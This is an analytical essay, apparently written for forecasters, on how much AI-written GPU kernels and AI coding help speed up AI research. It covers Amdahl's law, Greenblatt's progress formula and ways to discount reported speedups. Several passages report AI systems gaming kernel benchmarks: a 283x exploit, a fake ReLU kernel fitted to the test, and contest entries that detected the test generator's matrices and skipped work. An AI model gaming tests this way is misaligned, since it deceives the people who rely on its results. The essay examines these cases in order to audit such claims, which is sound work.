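A 1 percent saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, but it adds very little to the pace of AI progress. Kwa, the METR researcher who estimated uplift at Anthropic, puts the growth of computing at threefold a year. At that rate, a company's computing grows by 1 percent about every three days.

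### Deployed gains since 2025

Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, describes the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next TPU chips. In two days, the agent found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), which had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 percent. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1 percent figure from 2025 remains the best public measurement of the effect on a leading AI model.

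Some of Google's customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. By Amdahl's law, the changes must have affected at least half of the running time, because removing less than half could not have doubled the speed. The model's quality also improved. A faster kernel that gave the same answers would not have improved it, so AlphaEvolve probably also changed the model or its training method. The chemistry software company Schrödinger reports that its models for simulating molecules now train and run about four times faster.

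Averaging these results with Google's 1 percent would be misleading, because Klarna and Schrödinger probably started from code with more room for improvement than Gemini's. Google has every reason to spend expert time on Gemini's code. Gemini is the closer comparison for a forecaster interested in the most advanced models.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar agent at Meta, which sped up production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and cut kernel development time from weeks to hours. In one case study, none of the tested configurations became slower, and most ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast. These gains are substantial, but we can't tell how much Meta saved overall without knowing what share of its computing these workloads use.

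### Cheaper computing

Faster kernels help research partly by making computing cheaper. A company can use the savings to run more experiments or train a larger model. If it instead serves more customers or keeps the money, the kernel does little for research.

Extra computing does not speed up research in proportion, because people also have to think of experiments and interpret them. Kwa cites an approximation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

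progress multiplier = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45

Doubling a company's computing alone would make progress 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both inputs would make it twice as fast. The exponents are rough estimates, but we can use the formula to estimate how much a kernel speedup would speed up research.

Suppose all of Google's research computing, not just Gemini's training, became 1 percent cheaper. The progress multiplier would be 1.01^0.45, or about 1.0045, so a year's worth of progress would arrive about a day and a half early. Under this assumption, AlphaEvolve's 23 percent kernel speedup, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent, would speed up research by less than half a percent.

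The gain could be far larger if AI systems improved most of the kernels a company uses. Google's MaxKernel achieved an average speedup of 2.32 on eight production kernels. If every kernel improved that much and kernels accounted for all of the running time, the progress multiplier would be 2.32^0.45, or 1.46. This is a generous upper estimate. Such a gain would equal about nine months of growth in computing.

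But a company could not repeat this gain for long, because its kernels would approach the hardware limit. Further gains would have to come from better chips or from methods that need less calculation. AI might help with both, but kernel speedups don't measure whether it can.

### Engineers' time

AI-written kernels also free engineers for other work, a benefit that speedup figures don't measure. Google DeepMind's launch post reports that AlphaEvolve shortened kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and Meta reports a reduction from weeks to hours.

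Amdahl's law applies to people's work as well as to computers'. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's technical staff spend 4 percent of their time on kernels. If AI took over all of this work, they could do everything else about 1/0.96 = 1.04 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula converts this to a progress multiplier of about 1.02. The gain is larger than AlphaEvolve's kernel would bring by saving compute, but still small.

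The real saving could be smaller. Engineers may have to check the new kernels, explain to the agent what they need, or fix what breaks in production. A kernel expert may also be less productive at other research than at kernels.

The saving could also be larger, because researchers try different designs when kernels are easy to write. If an agent can write good kernels for an unusual network design in hours, researchers can give the design a fair test. This might matter more than the engineering time saved, but it is very hard to measure, since nobody knows how many good designs researchers have rejected because of slow kernels.

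### Anthropic's estimate of the progress multiplier

Kernels are only one kind of work that AI now does, so its total effect on researchers could be much greater. In April 2026, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. But the company estimated that its overall progress multiplier was below 2×. It thought that reaching 2× through staff productivity would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than staff had reported.

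On Anthropic's training test, a single well-defined task, the same model's average speedup was about 52×.

Anthropic gave two reasons why uplift produces so little progress. First, ideas that look promising in small experiments have to work at large scale before anyone can rely on them, and testing them takes a great deal of computing, however quickly someone wrote the code. Second, research effort has diminishing returns. Anthropic expected that even doubling staff or each person's productivity would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress.

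The 4× figure comes from people's impressions, which may be wrong. In a METR trial in 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 2.7×. However, inexperience with AI tools explains part of the developers' error, and Anthropic's staff use these tools all the time.

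### Kwa's estimate from code output

Kwa's note of July 2026 tries to measure uplift without asking anyone how productive they feel. It starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. Researchers also read, plan and discuss, so eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research. Kwa assumes that coding took half of their time before AI, that AI doesn't help with anything else, and that each line of new code is as valuable as an old one. A standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, then gives

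researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where the exponent is the share of time that used to go to coding.

This calculation also assumes a particular answer to the question of how useful extra code is when nothing else speeds up. A more general formula allows for other answers:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the uplift, β is the share of time that coding used to take, g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of everything else, and the formula becomes 1/((1 − β) + β/g), which is Amdahl's law.

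Amdahl's law is thus the most pessimistic version of the model. It suits a training run, where the amount of calculation is fixed, but it seems too strict for researchers' work. If coding took half their time and extra code were useless without more of everything else, they would never write more than twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much. So either much of the extra code is useful in itself, or much of it is padding.

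Kwa found that the estimate hardly depends on σ. If extra code is of limited use (σ = 0.5), researchers move their time to other work, so producing eight times as much code takes a 23-fold speedup in coding, and the uplift is 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute for other work (σ = 3), researchers spend almost all their time coding, so a 4.2-fold speedup is enough, and the uplift is 3.07. The uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 in another version, where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

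σ matters more for kernels because nobody has observed how output changed. If AI makes kernel work 50 times faster at the company whose staff spend 4 percent of their time on it, uplift is 1.04 with σ at 0 and 1.17 with σ at 1. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a company gains little from a tenth version of a kernel that already runs near the hardware limit.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that new code is as valuable as old code. AI often writes more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who could be compared wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task with AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4, which puts uplift between 1.84 and 2.08 in the version with unimportant code. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand,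 and some may write more code because it has become more fun.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff produce only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the simple version of Kwa's model gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also suspects that changes in who counts as a contributor are a bigger problem than Kwa suggests.

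The figure could also be higher, because Kwa's model doesn't count AI's help with reading, planning or analysis. If AI makes this other work 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 seems more likely than not, but a better estimate would need data on what the code does and whether anyone uses it.

### Why estimates of the multiplier differ

Kwa attributes the difference from Anthropic's much lower figure mainly to Anthropic estimating overall progress rather than researcher uplift. That explains only part of the difference, because Kwa and Anthropic also seem to disagree about how uplift turns into progress. Greenblatt's formula needs an uplift of about 3.5 to double the rate of progress. Anthropic's statement implies that doubling it takes an uplift of around 40, ten times what its staff reported. If Anthropic's estimate has the same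 form as Greenblatt's, its exponent must be about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2.

| Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier with Greenblatt's exponent (0.55) | With the exponent implied by Anthropic (0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.30 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

Anthropic hasn't published its method, so the exponent of 0.19 is only an inference, and the company may use a more complicated relationship. The exponent doesn't depend much on what "roughly ten times" means. It would be 0.23 if the necessary uplift were five times the reported one, and 0.16 if it were twenty times.

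With Greenblatt's exponent, the staff's own estimate of 4× would already have put Anthropic past a doubling of its pace in April, but with the lower exponent the company would still be far from doubling it. Uncertainty about how uplift translates into progress therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the uplift itself, and better kernel benchmarks can't reduce the uncertainty about that translation.

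Progress can be fast even when the multiplier is low. Kwa considers a case in which uplift reaches 3.52 while a company's computing grows eightfold over two years. AI assistance doubles the pace of progress under Greenblatt's formula, but the total pace rises about fivefold because the company has also bought many more chips.

### Measures of pace at the laboratories

A company can also measure how quickly its models improve and then ask how much of any acceleration is due to AI, rather than starting from uplift. Anthropic does this with its capability index, which uses results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on one scale. A model doesn't need to have taken every test to get a score. Anthropic then fits one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, and compares their slopes.

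The method works less well for the newest models. Most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain, and the lines are based on only a few models. The index's jump in April also reflected work people had done with older models, so it couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up the development of later models.

Anthropic regards the index mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. It reasons that AI can't be accelerating progress if models aren't improving faster than before. This rules out only net acceleration, since AI may be maintaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed. A faster rise in the index could come from AI, more computing power, more staff or a lucky discovery, so Anthropic had to interview the people behind the April gains.

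Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. This is close to what Amdahl's law predicts, since speeding up some parts of a process does little to speed up the whole if the other parts take as long as before.

Google's figures for code illustrate the difference. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and then to 75 percent. In one case, developers and agents moved a complex body of code to a new system six times faster than a year earlier. If coding takes half of a developer's time, and AI removes three quarters of that work without adding other work, the developer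 becomes 1.6 times as productive. But people still review the code, so the gain is probably smaller. The 75 percent figure also covers all of Google, and most of its developers don't do AI research.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic in an interview on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next systems, which is much less than AI doing that work alone.

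This remark may be consistent with the October report, because AI could be a major factor in merely keeping up the pace. Things may also have changed in the intervening weeks. But the October finding is better evidence about the pace, because it came from a formal assessment, while the interview included no measurement of what would have happened without AI. The finding still can't show how large AI's contribution was.

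Anthropic's September estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work measures AI's role more directly, but it is a share of work, not a speedup. If Claude's 26 percent required no human time and replaced work that people would otherwise have done, staff could get through the rest 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The progress multiplier would then be 1.18 with Greenblatt's exponent or 1.06 with the lower one. The gain could be smaller if people spent a lot of time supervising Claude, or if Claude mostly did extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. It could be larger if some of that extra work led to important discoveries.

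*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much companies really automate, and proposes collecting other data. One proposed metric is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to things such as computing rather than to people. This share should rise if AI were replacing researchers. It would also rise if a company bought chips faster than it hired staff, so it would have to be read alongside other evidence.

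The cleanest way to measure what AI contributes is to assign work at random to people who may use AI and people who may not. METR ran such a trial with developers in 2025. By the time Kwa wrote in 2026, developers were so reluctant to work without AI that METR couldn't run another.

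## How forecasters should discount a reported speedup

A forecaster who reads that an AI system has made kernels twice as fast usually can't rerun them or see how much computing the developer saved. The forecaster can still roughly estimate how much of the gain will survive in use, based on audits, stricter benchmarks and the few published results from deployed kernels. One way is to ask six questions about the claim, starting with those whose answers could make the number worthless. This proposed procedure has no track record yet.

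Forecasters often discount benchmark results by adding time. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, uses a method called benchmarks-and-gaps, which predicts when AI systems will reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time they will need to handle real work. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this approach has been unreliable because people are poor judges of which abilities a task requires and keep discovering new gaps after AI systems have closed the old ones.

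Kernel engineering has such gaps too. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a team of agents given a project as specific as "Optimize this kernel" must still work out which approach to start with, who does what and how to combine the results. But researchers have measured several of these gaps, so a forecaster can discount the speedup itself.

### Six questions about a speedup

Some answers lower the number. Others are a reason to ignore it, because no discount can rescue a meaningless measurement.

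| Question | Lower the number if | Ignore the number if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the kernel do the work? | Reviewers looked for exploits but probably missed a few | Nobody looked for exploits, or the kernel beats the hardware limit and nobody can explain how |
| What was the baseline? | It was eager PyTorch, or ran at higher precision than the new kernel | The developer doesn't name it |
| Which held-out tests did it pass? | Some of the gain disappears on new inputs | It gives silent wrong answers on inputs that users will have |
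| How much search did it take? | The search cost a large part of what the kernel will save | The claim is about a trend, and search effort is unknown |
| What share of real computation does it affect? | The share is small | The claim is about a whole program, and nobody can estimate the share |
| What did it do for research? | People still chose, checked and installed the kernels | The speedup is the only evidence |

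Forecasters should ignore a speedup that comes from an exploit, because its size has nothing to do with the kernel's quality. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes an AI-written kernel that scored a 283x speedup after filling in only 0.3 percent of its output. The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. Modest speedups need checking as much as huge ones. Another faulty kernel had a believable speedup of 1.74x, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The task called for a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, but the kernel applied it to chunks of 1,024, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1.

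A summer 2026 contest shows how much held-out tests can matter. GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, invited people and their agents to write fast kernels for QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two factors that are easier to work with. The winning kernel ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's routine. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, then ran the top five entries on 1,050 test cases from the organizers' generator, using the same accuracy checker. The winner failed 155, the other four failed between 3 and 357, and the baseline passed them all. Four of the five entries contained code that detected how the generator builds its matrices. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they fitted a known pattern, processed only 768 of their 1,024 columns.

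Forecasters should discount the winner's 107-fold speedup by far more than its 15 percent failure rate. Suppose a user checks every answer and redoes the bad ones with NVIDIA's routine. If all inputs take equally long and 155 in 1,050 fail, the average time per input is 1/107 + 0.148 = 0.157 of the original, a speedup of about 6.4 before counting the time spent on checks. With the fourth-placed entry's failure rate of 0.3 percent, a 107-fold speedup would fall only to about 82. The audit deliberately covered a wide range of matrices, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

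Good held-out tests also vary conditions such as grid size and GPU load. In Gallego's study, grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed code that the models had tailored to powers of two. *Omokage* (2026) lists an AI-written kernel that gave wrong answers in 3 of 50,350 calls on an idle GPU but in 11.9 percent of calls when four processes shared the chip. A test on an idle machine would probably have missed the fault.

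A fault in a kernel doesn't prove that the AI system cheated, because kernels in production software have faults too. *Racer* (2026) reports 82 bugs in 2,408 such kernels, about one for every 29. Forecasters should discount a reported speedup for any fault, whatever its cause, but they need evidence from the code before calling the fault an exploit.

Heavy search weakens a reported speedup as evidence about the model, but it isn't a reason to expect a smaller speedup for users. One participant in the QR contest described making more than 1,500 submissions with a coding agent in two weeks and finishing twelfth out of 183. Reaching the same rank with five submissions would have been much more impressive.

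AI-written kernels can often speed up only a small share of a workload's computation. The researchers who caught the 283-fold exploit also profiled seven workloads on A100 chips to estimate the share of running time that such kernels could plausibly affect. It was 9 to 17 percent for language models, 46 to 55 percent for an image network and 42 to 58 percent for a recommendation model. The share was lowest for the largest language model, which spent most of its time on matrix multiplication and attention. The researchers treated the existing kernels for these operations as optimal, which is a little too strict, since AlphaEvolve sped up one of Gemini's matrix multiplication kernels by 23 percent.

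### A claim of 2.0 worked through

Suppose a company reports a geometric mean speedup of 2.0 over ordinary PyTorch on a benchmark like KernelBench, and no outsider has audited the kernels. A forecaster could discount the claim as follows.

A fairer baseline and stricter tests reduced the best model's speedup in KernelBench-Verified from 1.43 to 0.88. If they would reduce this claim in the same proportion, the speedup becomes

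2.0 × (0.88 / 1.43) = 1.23

Gallego found that 30 percent of gains disappeared in held-out tests. If 30 percent of the company's kernels bring no gain in use, and they looked as good as the others in testing, the geometric mean loses 30 percent of its logarithm:

1.23^0.7 = 1.16

If such kernels take up 30 percent of the company's computation, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/1.16) = 1.04

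Under Greenblatt's formula, which raises an increase in computing to the power 0.45, this gives a progress multiplier of about 1.02. A year's progress would arrive about a week early if the company used the savings for research.

The first two steps matter even though the share of computation strongly limits the result. Applying Amdahl's law directly to the reported kernel speedup of 2.0 would have given an overall speedup of 1.18, a gain of 18 percent. Correcting the kernel speedup first reduces that gain to 4 percent.

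### Why the result is only a rough guide

These factors vary. The ratio of 0.88 to 1.43 comes from one model's first drafts across all of KernelBench. Using the same model's results on single operations would reduce the claimed speedup of 2.0 to 1.31, and using its results on short sequences of operations would reduce it to 1.02. Much of the reduction came from turning on TF32 in the baseline. That correction wouldn't apply if the company had run both its kernels and PyTorch in BF16.

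The calculation may also count one error twice. KernelBench-Verified excluded kernels that failed on new input values, and some of those kernels would also be among the 30 percent that fail in use. The two studies varied different things, so the overlap is probably partial, but nobody has measured it.

Gallego's 30 percent is a share of winning kernels, but the calculation treats it as a share of the logarithmic gain, which can be very different. One of Opus 4.7's kernels had a speedup of 8.36 on the tested settings and 1.18 on the held-out one. It counted as a success because it was still more than 5 percent faster than the original, even though it had lost over 90 percent of its logarithmic gain. The true loss across all 53 wins could therefore be larger than 30 percent, or it could be smaller if the kernels that failed started with smaller gains.

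A uniform discount is also too harsh because users can keep the old code wherever the new kernel is slower. Suppose two kernels have reported speedups of 3.0 and 1.0. Scaling both by 0.88/1.43 gives 1.85 and 0.62, with a geometric mean of 1.07. A sensible engineer would install only the first kernel and keep the old code in place of the second, which raises the geometric mean to 1.36.

The scaffold affects several steps at once. A discount based on first drafts may be too large for an agent that revises its code, but more rounds of feedback also give the agent more chances to tune its code to the test. A forecaster needs held-out results from the same scaffold to tell which effect is larger.

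The table below shows how much the estimate can vary under reasonable assumptions. The pessimistic run uses KernelBench-Verified's results for short sequences of operations. The optimistic run assumes that the company already used a fair baseline and strict tests, and that its agents can also improve matrix multiplication and attention. The shares of computation and the losses of 50 and 10 percent are illustrative.

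| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported speedup | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After correcting the baseline and tests | 1.02 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| Logarithmic gain lost in use | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Speedup in use | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.87 |
| Share of computation | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Overall speedup | 1.001 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| Progress multiplier | 1.0004 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The same reported speedup could thus bring a year's progress forward by a few hours or by seven weeks. The correction for the baseline and tests makes the most difference. Changing only that correction in the central run moves the overall speedup between 1.004 and 1.13, compared with 1.01 to 1.09 for the share of computation and 1.03 to 1.05 for the loss in use. A forecaster with an hour to spend on a claim should therefore find out what the baseline was before refining the 30 percent.

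### How much a report should change a forecast

Forecasters may care less about the company's savings than about what its AI system can do. For that purpose, they can ask how much more likely the report would be if the system had the ability than if it didn't. The answer is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the report if the system has the ability) / (chance of the report if it doesn't)

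new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a system can regularly beat expert kernels. The developer then announces an unaudited 100-fold speedup. If an able system would produce such a score 60 percent of the time, and a weaker one would get it 40 percent of the time through an exploit, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the forecaster's estimate rises only to 27 percent.

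An independent audit might then confirm the kernel on new inputs and against expert code. An able system might get this far 50 percent of the time and a weaker one 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for the audited result is therefore 10, which raises the original 20 percent to 71 percent. The audit matters, even though the reported speedup is unchanged, because it rules out most of the ways a weaker system could have obtained the score.

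Repeated reports provide less evidence than they seem to if they share a weakness. Ten unaudited scores from the same flawed verifier are hardly stronger evidence than one, because a single exploit could explain them all. A forecaster who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and reach a probability of 94 percent.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which ability the forecaster is trying to assess. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives two reasons why AI systems do best on work that is easy to check. Companies can train models on it more easily, and the models can keep working until the check succeeds. Kernel tasks have both advantages, so even an audited kernel result may be weak evidence about AI systems' ability to do research that is harder to check.

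### The danger of discounting too much

The central estimate of 1.04 measures the savings from one set of kernels, and its low value isn't evidence that the AI system is weak. Most of the reduction from the reported speedup comes from how the company measured the kernels and how little of its computation they affect. The same system might do much better with another scaffold or on a task with more room for improvement.

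An exploit can be a sign of ability. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel included a real one for every input shape except the one used in the test. Zhang and colleagues describe this fallback as legitimate and correct for arbitrary inputs, so the model evidently could have done the task. The exploit also required detecting that the test used only positive numbers and finding a way to use that. A forecaster should discard the 374x speedup but shouldn't conclude that the model can't write kernels.

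Audits of reported speedups can be wrong too. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* lists ten measurement errors that its researchers made and later corrected, two of which hid real gains. In one, they gave the reference network and the new one different random weights, which made three correct kernels look badly wrong. In the other, a homemade timing program let the GPU's clock slow down between runs, so they retracted a real speedup. They caught four of the ten errors by running a kernel they already knew to be good through the whole process. Forecasters can put more trust in a negative audit if the auditors ran the same check.

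Recent forecasting records are another reason for caution. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in October and found that most forecasters had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

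Two of Todd's own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. He also predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year early. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

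He gives two main reasons for his early errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old and new trends. He also paid too little attention to ratios. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. A kernel forecaster could easily make the first mistake by treating every surprising speedup as a reason to return to the older, slower trend.

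Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, and raised this to about 75 percent in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70 to 90 percent. AI 2027 describes unusually fast progress, so most other people could still have predicted too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a clearer case of predicting too much. Some forecasters expected scores of around 90 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best models ended the year at around 80 percent.

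Todd's results mostly concern mathematics, coding and company revenue, so forecasters can't take a correction factor for kernels from them. But he notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. The worst errors were in forecasts of what AI systems could do. Kernel forecasters might therefore discount a reported speedup heavily as evidence about the pace of research, and much less as evidence about whether AI can write fast kernels.

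### Which reports deserve the most weight

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls it "fundamentally flawed" to rely on benchmarks to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs. That criticism is a good reason to rank kernel benchmarks below evidence from real use, though it doesn't seem to justify ignoring them altogether.

| Kind of report, weakest first | Example | What it supports |
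|---|---|---|
| Unaudited peak speedup | Sakana AI's 381 | Almost nothing |
| Unaudited average over a weak baseline | GPT-5.5's 1.43 on the original KernelBench | The system can write some working kernels |
| Average on a fixed task, with the developer's own checks | Anthropic's training test | Newer models are better than older ones at this task |
| Verified kernels against the fastest available baseline | GPT-5.6's median of 1.235 on 22 kernels | Real but modest gains on these operations |
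| Gain over production kernels | Google's 2.32 on eight kernels | AI can improve on experts' work in some cases |
| Deployed kernel with measured savings | AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time | The kernel makes AI development cheaper |
| Deployed kernel with measured savings and a full record of human work | AlphaEvolve comes closest, with weeks of expert effort cut to days | AI has taken over a known part of the job |

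The order isn't strict, because companies choose which deployments to announce. A careful audit of fifty ordinary kernels could be more informative than one announced success.

A record of human work belongs at the top because even a large measured saving doesn't show who was responsible for it. An engineer may have found the slow operation, rejected a dozen bad kernels and rewritten the best one. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers divide their time and how the company distributes its computing. They consider headcount and computing fairly easy to track, while time records take more effort. They also advise using the measures together, since none follows automation perfectly. If kernel speedups rose while engineers spent as much time on kernels as before, the gains would probably reflect better tools more than automation.

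### Public records of each run

Forecasters would need to discount reported speedups much less if developers published what their systems did during each run. One engineer already does this for a live benchmark, separate from KernelBench despite sharing its name, that scores kernels against the hardware limit. In a funding proposal on the website Manifund, the engineer describes publishing every agent's full transcript and adding no result to the leaderboard until it passes an audit for reward hacking. Several impressive wins have failed the audit.

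The engineer also records how much text each model produced, arguing that a 15-fold speedup that took 800,000 tokens is a different claim from one that took 100,000. The proposed budget for running the benchmark for six months is $15,000. A third of that would pay for the engineer's time, most of which goes into the audits.

Other researchers have released similar records. Gallego published every candidate kernel, prompt, response and held-out result, so outsiders can check the judgement that a kernel was tuned to the test. Fountoulakis and colleagues recorded the failures in their audit in a form that others can replay. A complete record would also include the number of attempts, the disqualified runs, the software versions and every human instruction. Forecasters could then answer the questions about search and human involvement without guessing.

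Even when everything is published, people may not be able to review it. Dumoulin reports that the agents' kernels had a median length of about 7,000 lines and that agents write them faster than a person can audit them. Fountoulakis and colleagues propose using computer-checked mathematics to decide which inputs and accuracy checks a kernel should face. They have built a library of such results but have only planned the system that would apply them to kernels.

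Companies will also want to keep some records private, especially those for kernels used to train their best models. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures only with auditors or selected government officials. Even public benchmarks need some secrecy, because models can soon be tuned to published test inputs. Organizers could draw new inputs for each round and publish the old ones afterward.
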